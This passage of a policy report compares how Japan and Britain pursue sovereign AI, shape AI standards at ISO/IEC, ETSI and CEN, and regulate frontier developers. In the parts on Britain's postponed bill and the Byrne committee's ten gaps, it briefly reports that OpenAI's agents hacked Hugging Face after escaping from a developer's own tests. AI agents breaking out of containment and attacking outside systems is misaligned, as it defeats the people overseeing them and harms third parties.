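Japan's support for a SoftBank-led AI model shows the difference in scale. The government has offered up to ¥1 trillion, about $6.2 billion, over five years. That averages $1.24 billion a year. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, so the annual Japanese support is about 0.6 percent of Amazon's budget:

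$1.24 billion ÷ $220 billion ≈ 0.006

At that rate, Amazon would spend the whole five years' support in a little over ten days.

Comparing Japan's public subsidy with Amazon's total investment exaggerates Japan's disadvantage. The subsidy excludes the money that Japanese companies will add, while Amazon's total includes warehouses and many data centres that serve customers around the world instead of training new models. A country that wants a good model for factory robots does not need to match Amazon's spending. The comparison also leaves out Japan's skilled staff and useful data, which money cannot quickly buy. Still, Japan would be competing for chips and engineers with several companies that spend on this scale.

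### Google DeepMind in London

Britain has one of the world's leading AI laboratories, Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded it in London as DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and its headquarters are still in the city. It attracts researchers to Britain, and some later start companies or work for the government, including at UK AISI.

Google owns the models that its London researchers help to build, supplies the chips and data centres, and decides when to release the models. The British government can regulate or tax the London office, but it cannot order Google to share a model with British banks. Google is also subject to American export controls. If Washington issued a directive on a Google model, similar to the one in June, British researchers in London could lose access to a system they had helped to build.

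### Four strategies for sovereign AI

Sovereign AI means a state's capacity to develop, run or control the AI it depends on. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, accepts that some dependence on the US and China is unavoidable and sets out four strategies for limiting it:

- specialise in part of the AI supply chain
- align with one of the two superpowers
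- share sovereignty with other countries to gain influence
- hedge by using AI from several countries.

The Mythos episode showed the weakness of alignment with the United States. Japan's good relations with the US Treasury got it access to a model in three weeks, but neither Japan nor Britain received special treatment under the June directive. Specialisation could give a country something to trade, though it takes years and works only while customers cannot find another supplier.

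Hedging with other countries' models looks easier but has limits. Rees recommended that Britain build relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. During the June shutdown, Tokyo's Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security both launched models that they presented as alternatives to Anthropic's (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). But a bank worried about foreign control would hesitate to show its code to a Chinese security company. France's Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money, so switching to its models would leave some dependence on America. Models with downloadable weights are a better safeguard, because a user who already has a copy can keep running it after a cut-off.

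### National programmes

Kendall launched Britain's Sovereign AI Unit on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies, about as much as Amazon plans to invest in a day. In her launch speech, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026), she praised the host, the self-driving company Wayve, as an example of what Britain can build. Wayve's backers include Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and what she called the world's four leading semiconductor companies, so even this British success depends on foreign partners.

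Kendall did not see that as a failure. In June she said that Britain should become "a keystone in the global tech architecture", an indispensable partner with more leverage over others (*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*). She had already suggested that Britain could win 5 percent, or $50 billion, of a world market for AI chips worth $1 trillion in the early 2030s. Whether that share gave Britain leverage would depend on what it sold, because buyers can replace a supplier of that size unless nobody else makes its product.

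Japan aims to rank third in the world in AI, and Kendall said that Britain was already in the top three. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index for 2024 placed Britain fourth and Japan eleventh. A higher rank would help to attract investment and staff, but third place could still be far behind second. South Korea, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight of its own.

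Japan's Noetra project is developing Japanese models for robotics and other physical systems, with investment from 44 companies and organisations and research involving SoftBank, Sony, Honda and others. Japanese manufacturers have decades of factory data, and they can train a shared model on it without moving the raw data out of the plant, so competitors can work together without revealing their secrets.

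Noetra plans a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal 2028 and one for robotics around fiscal 2030. Its competitors will also have advanced by then. Noetra's planned computing cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could restrict access to the hardware even if Japanese developers wrote all of the model's code.

### Pooling strength

In April, Kendall proposed working with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to ARY News. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. These countries could share test results, warn each other of weaknesses and jointly ask developers for access.

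Japan, the EU and Britain sought separate arrangements over Mythos. Japan negotiated with the US Treasury, the EU negotiated with Anthropic, and Britain asked the White House for an exemption. Japan benefited from acting alone in May, so it would have had little reason to wait for a common European position. A joint group would also be limited because none of its members controls a model like Mythos. It would be most useful if members agreed beforehand to share access or defensive tools when only one of them had obtained a model, and if the developers' contracts allowed it.

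Brookings proposes a larger project in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool computing power, research and some data for industrial AI, while each country kept control of its own applications. American companies are less dominant in AI for factories and infrastructure than in general-purpose AI. Japan could contribute robotics and precision engineering, South Korea memory chips, and Europe money and a large market. Britain could join later.

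Governments would create demand by promising to buy the results. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, while the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) would receive up to €10 billion of public money. Even a small share of the €2 trillion could give suppliers the steady orders they need to borrow and invest. Airbus grew with the help of binding orders and a company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had neither and never produced a competitor to American cloud companies.

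The project faces serious obstacles, many of which Brookings acknowledges. It would probably need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes might provide tens of billions. New EU borrowing could require unanimity, procurement rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, and Japan and South Korea do not fully trust each other with technology. China is also much stronger in this field than the United States. In 2024, China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and had about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan.

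Brookings therefore advises the group to avoid competing on price and focus on hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where customers may refuse a Chinese supplier for security reasons. This is the most convincing part of the plan because it builds on existing demand. It would still not give the members the frontier model for cyber defence that they lacked in 2026.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. Brookings counts 24 signatories. Britain is a member, as are Japan and South Korea, which both joined before the EU. The EU signed in late June 2026 after initial opposition from France. The group can help members find alternatives to Chinese minerals and coordinate investment in chips. This is a substantial benefit for Japan, which has faced Chinese restrictions on rare earths.

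Pax Silica is of doubtful use against American pressure, since Washington leads it. On 14 August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter that would tell the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's new AI cooperation organisation, but the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover an independent project among US allies.

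The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If it became policy, Japan might have to choose between American supply chains and some of the joint projects that Brookings recommends. Brookings wants middle powers to work inside Pax Silica to counter Chinese coercion, and outside it on models, data and procurement. That would suit Japan and the United Kingdom well, provided the United States accepted it.

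### Does Japan's industry give it bargaining power?

Japanese companies are major suppliers of silicon wafers, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits, and the equipment that applies those chemicals. Without these products, chipmakers would struggle to produce the Nvidia processors that the American AI industry needs. South Korea's chip industry helped it win American waivers after 2022, so a country in this position can sometimes protect its own companies.

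Using that power would be risky. When Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip materials to South Korea in 2019, Seoul responded by encouraging domestic production and looking for other suppliers. A threat against the United States would also hurt Japanese exporters and endanger a relationship that Japan relies on for its defence. American export rules already cover some foreign-made chip equipment that uses American technology, and Washington could retaliate by restricting the Nvidia chips that Noetra needs. Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure and sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides.

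Robotics gives Japan less leverage over Washington, because American buyers have other suppliers and the leading rival is China. That leverage could grow if American companies need Japanese factory data, or reliable machines for sites where they will not use Chinese ones.

There is no public sign that Japan used any of these strengths to get Mythos. Katayama emphasised the financial links between the two countries and Bessent's commitment. In a future dispute, Japan's position in the chip industry might help it secure advance warning of a cut-off, or continued access for banks and hospitals. Japan would find it much harder to win a say over which models American companies may release, because Washington regards that as a matter of its own national security.

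## Technical standards for AI

Britain and Japan each have one vote on the international committee that writes AI standards, the same as the United States or China, although neither could insist on access to Mythos. A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to define, make, test or manage something, so that buyers, suppliers and inspectors can work from the same text. Some standards fix a measurement, such as the size of a screw thread, but most AI standards so far define terms or describe what an organisation should do, such as how to assess risks and keep records.

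### How a voluntary document gains force

A company is normally free to ignore a standard, but its customers may insist on it. A hospital or a bank can write the standard into a contract, and a government can require it from anyone bidding for public work. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a government whose rules differ may have to justify the difference.

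Laws can also refer to standards, and the EU relies heavily on this method. Under the AI Act, the Commission checks whether a finished European standard reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows such a "harmonised" standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. It may choose another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

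### The international committee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created their AI committee, SC 42, in 2017. It is part of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. In JTC 1, 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026). The members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Japanese Industrial Standards Committee.

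A project usually starts with a proposal from one of these members, and it goes ahead only if enough of the others will supply experts. A working group writes a draft, and the national bodies comment on it and eventually vote. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process often takes about three years.

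Other organisations can read the committee's documents and contribute without voting. ISO lists many, including the European Commission, the OECD, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks.

SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020 and has now published 58, according to ISO. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which describes a management system for AI. Under the standard, an organisation sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model.

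### Who leads the work

The United States holds the two most senior posts in SC 42's administration. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab is chair until the end of 2027. China hosted the committee's first full meeting, in Beijing in 2018.

Convenors, who run the working groups, also have some influence, because they organise the meetings and look for wording that everyone can accept. A simple count of the convenors of the first five working groups, as they stood around 2020, gives one each to five countries:

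| Working group | Convenor from |
|---|---|
| Basic concepts and terms | Canada |
| Data | United States |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Use cases and applications | Japan |
| Computational approaches | China |

By number of convenors, Japan was level with the United States and China, while Britain had none. But this count gives all five groups equal weight. The Irish convenor's group dealt with risk management, which affects what companies do, while the Japanese convenor's group collected more than 100 examples of how people use AI. The count also leaves out the experts who edit individual standards, and convenors change over time.

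Countries can also influence standards without chairing groups. A policy workshop of British academics and officials, summarised in BISA's *Policy Lab on governance and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), concluded that China's manufacturing strength lets it influence global technical standards. If Chinese factories make most of a product, other companies may have to make their own products compatible with Chinese designs, even if a committee has chosen a different standard.

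### Britain's AI security code

Britain had more success when it brought a finished text to a standards body. In May 2024 the government consulted on a draft code of practice for protecting AI systems from cyberattack. The draft built on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published with its American counterpart in November 2023. The government planned from the start to turn the code into a global standard.

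The UK government chose ETSI, a telecommunications standards body based in France with more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, to develop a new standard for AI cyber security. The government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) gives three reasons: industry has a key role at ETSI, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast. Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question about this plan, 80 percent supported it. Some of the others thought a new standard was unnecessary, and some wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once, but it kept them voluntary.

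| Date | Text | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Draft code | 12 principles |
| 31 January 2025 | Final code | A 13th principle, on disposing of data and models, and a separate guide for companies |
| April 2025 | ETSI technical specification | Links to the EU AI Act's legal roles and to ISO/IEC's stages in the life of an AI system |
| 8 December 2025 | European standard EN 304 223 | Other organisations' documents became background reading |

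The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers a system from design to disposal and assigns responsibility for each step. It distinguishes developers from "system operators" (the organisations that put AI to use) and "data custodians" (who control the data). In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

Several requirements deal with attacks that ordinary software does not face, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples in a model's training data. Developers have to document where they got public training data so that they can check whether they used a source later found to be poisoned, and the code recommends recording the web address and date. Developers that let outsiders connect to a model have to limit attacks through that connection, perhaps by restricting how often anyone can query it. Developers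 must also test every model they release, publish a way to report weaknesses and prepare a plan for incidents.

Most of the provisions in ETSI's April specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), match the British ones word for word. The European standard still explains one of its categories by referring to what "the voluntary Code" expects, a phrase its editors evidently missed.

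One change affected Japan. The April specification listed the Hiroshima code of conduct among the documents "necessary for the application" of the text. The final version, reproduced in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), moved all the references, including the Hiroshima code, to a list of background documents that a company does not need in order to comply.

The last stage gave national standards bodies in more than 30 European countries a chance to comment and vote. Britain still takes part through BSI, although it has left the EU. The AI Standards Hub helped collect British views at an online session on 6 November 2025, as the government official Issy Hall explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. The Alan Turing Institute has run the hub with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory since 2022, to help British companies, researchers and charities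 follow AI standards and take part in writing them.

### Who uses the security standard?

The European standard was adopted less than 19 months after Britain began its consultation. Estonia, Slovenia and Serbia are among the countries that have since made it a national standard. National standards bodies were due to adopt the text by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standard, so these adoptions are limited evidence of enthusiasm.

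ETSI hopes the requirements will be used beyond Europe. Its *A world first* (2026) reports that ETSI has compared them with American guidance on AI and cybersecurity and with Singapore's AI security guidelines, so that companies can see where they overlap.

It is much less clear how many companies follow the standard. In January 2026 ETSI was still developing a method for checking compliance, and the British government was trying to raise awareness of the standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). Awareness of Britain's other security codes is low. Only 16 percent of businesses and charities had heard of its cyber governance code about a year after its launch, according to a survey reported in SecureWorld's *UK Survey Shows Gap Between Perceived Security, Operational Resilience*. By May 2026 the government had still not made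 its promised update to align its own code with ETSI's text.

Britain did very well at setting the agenda and getting the standard adopted. The standard should also last, because ETSI now owns the text and the project had already survived the change of government in July 2024. There is no good evidence yet that it has changed what frontier developers do. Most of them already had security teams, and the standard is undemanding about protecting model weights, the most important issue for their models. Where the weights could be confidential, developers must put "proportionate protections" in place, but they can decide for themselves what is proportionate.

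### Japan's work on AI quality

Japan also started with a domestic text, the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, published it in June 2020. Japanese manufacturers knew how to check a conventional machine part against a specification, but they had no comparable method for a system that learns from examples, since nobody writes out the rules it follows.

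The guideline starts with how a product will be used. The developer decides how much harm an error could cause, how accurate the system needs to be and how far it has to treat people equally, and sets a target level for each. The developer then checks the data and the model, more thoroughly for higher target levels. For a camera that recognises traffic lights, the developer would list the conditions that matter, such as rain, darkness and low sun, and check that the training data contains enough examples of each combination. The developer would also test whether small changes to an image alter the answer, and would keep checking the product after it went on sale.

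AIST's guideline is closer to engineering than most of Britain's code, and it suits Japan, which puts AI into cars and factory machines. AIST has revised the guideline several times, but it has remained a Japanese document. Britain took one text through a single body until it became a standard, while Japanese experts have had to spread their ideas across several international projects, where their contribution is harder to see.

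Japan has also tried to make existing AI guidance compatible. In 2024 its new AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* with NIST's risk management framework, which many American companies use. They compared the terms first and then, in September, the contents. NIST's list of what makes AI trustworthy and Japan's list of principles both include safety, security, privacy and fairness. But Japan's list also covers education, fair competition and innovation, which are aims for society more than properties of a system.

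A Japanese company that already follows its own government's guidelines can use the comparison with the American framework to explain its practices to an American customer. Neither side had to change its text, so the work was quick, but Japan was fitting its guidelines to the American framework without gaining any say over it. Britain may be a more equal partner. In June 2026 Britain and Japan promised "multilateral coordination on international standards and regulation" for important technologies, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

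### Europe's own standards

The EU requested its own standards for the AI Act instead of simply adopting SC 42's. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the law's high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has been slow. The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, more than three years after the request.

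EN 18286 describes the quality management system that the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI. It overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for running an organisation responsibly, but follows particular legal duties. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) says that British experts led the work with colleagues from EU countries. BSI has an interest in advertising this. If the claim is right, Britons helped to decide how companies comply with a law on which Britain had no vote, although they could not change the law's aims.

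BSI also announced that the standard gave companies a presumption of conformity. That announcement was probably premature in July, since the Commission had to review the standard first. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as a harmonised standard in force from 14 October.

Many of the other standards are still in draft, including those for risk management, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, according to a 2026 list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. CEN's separate European standard on AI cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, is also a draft and went out for public comment in May 2026. The CEN standard limits Britain's success at ETSI. ETSI says its standard can support the security requirements of the AI Act, but Estonia's standards body lists no EU law that it supports. If the Commission accepts the CEN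 text, companies selling high-risk AI in Europe will have a stronger reason to follow CEN's standard than ETSI's.

### Formal standards and frontier AI

The three years that EN 18286 took are a long time in frontier AI. At UK AISI's estimate from November 2025, a doubling every eight months, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would grow about 27-fold in the 38 months between the Commission's request and publication:

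2^(38 ÷ 8) ≈ 27

A standard for record-keeping would remain reasonably useful through the approval process, but one that lists specific dangerous capabilities, or the tests for them, could be out of date before the final vote.

To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a late AI standard could skip its final vote if the earlier public consultation went well. They would deal with comments from the consultation in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also asked JTC 21 to finish key drafts in small groups of already active experts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This makes it harder for a trade union or a small charity to join late.

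Companies already have the advantage, because they can pay staff to attend meetings for years. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 percent of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies. The figure does not show whose wording was adopted, and a standard written without engineers from industry might be useless. But companies have an obvious interest in requirements they already meet. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

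For the most capable models, the EU itself used the July 2025 code of practice instead of waiting for a formal standard. The code was ready a year before EN 18286.

Supporters of Britain's approach similarly argue that a method can become a standard in practice if enough people use it, and a committee can write it down later. NIST's framework was influential enough for Japan to compare its guidelines with it, though no international committee had adopted it. The British security code also began as guidance from one government and its partners. UK AISI's free testing software, the evaluation standards it is due to publish this month, and the joint tests run by the institutes' network could follow the same route. MLCommons' place alongside SC 42 gives benchmark writers a way to bring their methods to the formal committee.

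This is the more promising route for frontier AI, because testers can revise a method in weeks. It depends on developers' cooperation even more than a formal standard does, because a method will not become normal practice if the leading companies refuse to use it. Evaluators also have to keep some test questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass. A public standard can therefore specify how to run a test and report the result, but the questions have to stay with institutes with the staff to keep writing new ones.

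## AI laws at home

Standards committees and testing institutes depend on developers' cooperation, which a law could require. The EU has such a law. Japan and Britain ask other governments to agree on common rules, but Japan's AI law places almost no enforceable duties on companies, and Britain has no law on frontier AI.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The act treats AI mainly as something Japan should develop and use more. It also states that improper use could lead to crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, and directs the government to ensure transparency.

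Article 7 gives businesses two duties. They should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The Act does not define cooperation or set a fine for refusing it. It also does not distinguish between a frontier developer and a shop that uses a chatbot.

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms, such as the Hiroshima code. Article 16 requires it to gather information about AI, analyse cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance or advice based on what it finds. Article 16 contains the Act's only power of investigation, which does not let officials enter an office, seize documents or make a developer hand over a model. Data protection regulators and the police keep their powers under other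 laws.

The Act also created the AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, and every cabinet minister is a member. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for the Cabinet to approve. It can ask ministries and public bodies for help and, where it sees a particular need, can also ask anyone else, including companies. The Cabinet approved the first plan in December 2025, with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

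### The second basic plan

The second plan followed seven months later. When the headquarters settled the draft on 10 July 2026, Sanae Takaichi said public and private investment should concentrate on three kinds of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. These were AI that makes industry more competitive, such as robotics; AI that relieves labour shortages; and AI for strategic fields such as defence and cybersecurity. She also wanted a Japanese platform for developing AI that controls machines.

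Takaichi also said ministries would overhaul existing regulations on the assumption that people will use AI, which will probably mean loosening many of them. She gave no timetable for her promised review of the AI Promotion Act and did not say whether companies would have to take part in government evaluations of their models.

The review could lead to very different laws. A modest amendment might let Japan's AI Safety Institute handle confidential information from companies that volunteer it. A stronger one would require developers to submit models for testing, giving Japan a power that the British institute lacks.

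### Britain's postponed bill

In a white paper of March 2023, Britain's government under Rishi Sunak decided against a general AI law. It instead asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, competition and data protection, to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force. This approach works reasonably well for an AI tool that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator already checks such products, but less well for a general-purpose model, which no single regulator covers.

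In May 2024, the Commons science committee still thought the approach was right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. But Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused to give the new AI Safety Institute early access to their models.

Labour went further in its manifesto that summer, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the idea in vaguer terms, and no bill followed. In December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers backed a campaign by the non-profit ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment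 minister.

The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not take up their demand. When peers raised AI regulation in June, a minister cited a Regulating for Growth Bill as an example of how the government would modernise regulation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that on 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain. That month more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human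 rights committee, proposed the ban. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave Labour's conference an odd reason for not legislating. He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

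Lawyers disagreed with Narayan about copyright. Breese quotes John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright law also does little about training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. American developers can therefore train their models at home and sell them to British customers.

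### The Byrne committee's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, makes the most detailed parliamentary case for a law. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the committee, which also has Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. The committee praises UK AISI but observes that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

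The committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework:

- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- too little control over training, containment and the internal use of unreleased models
- no duty to show evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or stop a model
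- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- weak rules on liability and compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth gap is especially important for frontier AI. The EU's rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a developer's own tests. The eighth gap concerns models with downloadable weights, which a developer cannot recall once people have copied them.

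The committee wants laws aimed at known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It thinks none of these would be enough alone. It also argues that regulation need not slow growth, because people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, but more than a billion people already use AI without the protections the committee proposes.

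Its weakest point is enforcement abroad. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The EU uses the same method, but it can threaten developers with the loss of a market more than six times as populous as Britain's.

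### Has the Burnham government promised an AI bill?

Britain has not passed a dedicated AI law. On 2 December 2026 Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wanted an international agreement first and dedicated AI legislation afterwards. Four days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that no single country could pass a law on frontier AI by itself, and that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". According to Constantin, he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, days after the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm.

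Yet the government had already asked Parliament for some power over AI companies. In a statement on 12 October, the minister said he was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal with AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The bill protects essential services such as energy, health and drinking water, and he wanted it to help with reporting near misses and learning from incidents. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October and will set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

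Critics saw a much larger change. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that ministers would be able to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and punish those that refused. Yet by Smith's account, the bill would cover a developer because an energy company or data centre relied on its model. That could still include OpenAI or Anthropic, but the power would concern the safety of essential services, not every risk from a new model.

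The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and Parliament had not finished with it four days later. If the cybersecurity bill's AI clause becomes law in a strong form, Britain will have taken on part of the role Reynolds rejected.

### If a developer refuses

Suppose a developer releases a model and refuses to show a government the results of its tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The European Commission could demand the documents under the AI Act and fine the company if it refused or supplied misleading information. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission could also run its own tests on the model and, if it found a serious risk, order the company to restrict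 the model or withdraw it from the European market.

Britain's AI Security Institute could only ask again, because it has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Other British regulators can compel answers within their own fields. For example, the data protection regulator could require the developer to explain how it had used personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, could demand information about illegal content on a service covered by the Online Safety Act. Neither has a general power to demand the results of a biological weapons test.

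In Japan, the government could remind the company of its duty to cooperate, give it guidance and perhaps make the refusal public. The company might well comply if it wants Japanese government contracts, but it would face no legal penalty for ignoring the request.

| | EU | Britain, early December 2026 | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand safety documents | Yes | Only within existing regulators' fields | Can ask, and companies have a duty to cooperate |
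| Test a model against the developer's wishes | Yes | No, though the cyber bill may allow it for suppliers to essential services | No, though the Act is under review |
| Fine for refusing | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | None for refusing UK AISI | None under the Act |
| Order a model off the market | Yes, for serious risks | No general power | No |

### Do light rules help a country lead?

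Supporters of light regulation think it makes a country a better broker. Japan could offer the Hiroshima code to both Washington and Brussels partly because it was not trying to export a law of its own. A government with few rules can also change its policy quickly, which is useful when a model's abilities can double within months.

They also fear losing access to models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI law that could explain its 7 percent. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would account for about four delayed or withheld releases in every hundred.

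Reynolds's concern is more serious for pre-release testing. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials worry that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Britain's market is small enough that a developer could leave without losing much. However, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, when Britain had no such regulator, so holding off on creating one does not guarantee access.

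The evidence on whether light rules attract investment is mixed. They may help attract AI companies to Japan, but France announced large private investments in AI at the Paris summit, in the same month that the AI Act's first prohibitions took effect. Cheap electricity, skilled staff and customers probably matter more to most investors than a duty to document a model.

Opponents argue that a country without binding rules has little for others to copy. A government that wants to regulate AI needs definitions, duties, deadlines and penalties that its lawyers can adapt. Britain also weakens its position if it asks the G20 for safeguards it will not impose at home, because other governments can reasonably ask why they should go first. Reynolds would answer that Britain has hardly any frontier developers to regulate, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the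 developers and no rules. That answer is weaker for Britain than it would be for Japan, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

A government that depends on a few companies' goodwill may also become too close to them. CERRE notes that concentrated private power makes companies easier to monitor but leaves the state open to capture, meaning that it starts to serve the companies' interests. Onwurah raised a British example in her letter. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest".

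### Which model do other countries copy?

Countries that pass AI laws have tended to borrow more from Europe than from Japan. Like the EU's law, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" uses and for models trained with very large amounts of compute. But its maximum fine is only ₩30 million, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Neither law simply copies the EU's, and both governments had their own reasons to regulate.

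Australia's approach now looks very much like Britain's, although Australia may have arrived at it independently. In December 2025 it dropped a plan for compulsory safeguards on high-risk AI, chose to rely mainly on existing laws and announced an AI safety institute. Governments that have used Japan's Act as a model are harder to find, even in Southeast Asia, where Japan has worked hardest to promote the Hiroshima Process.

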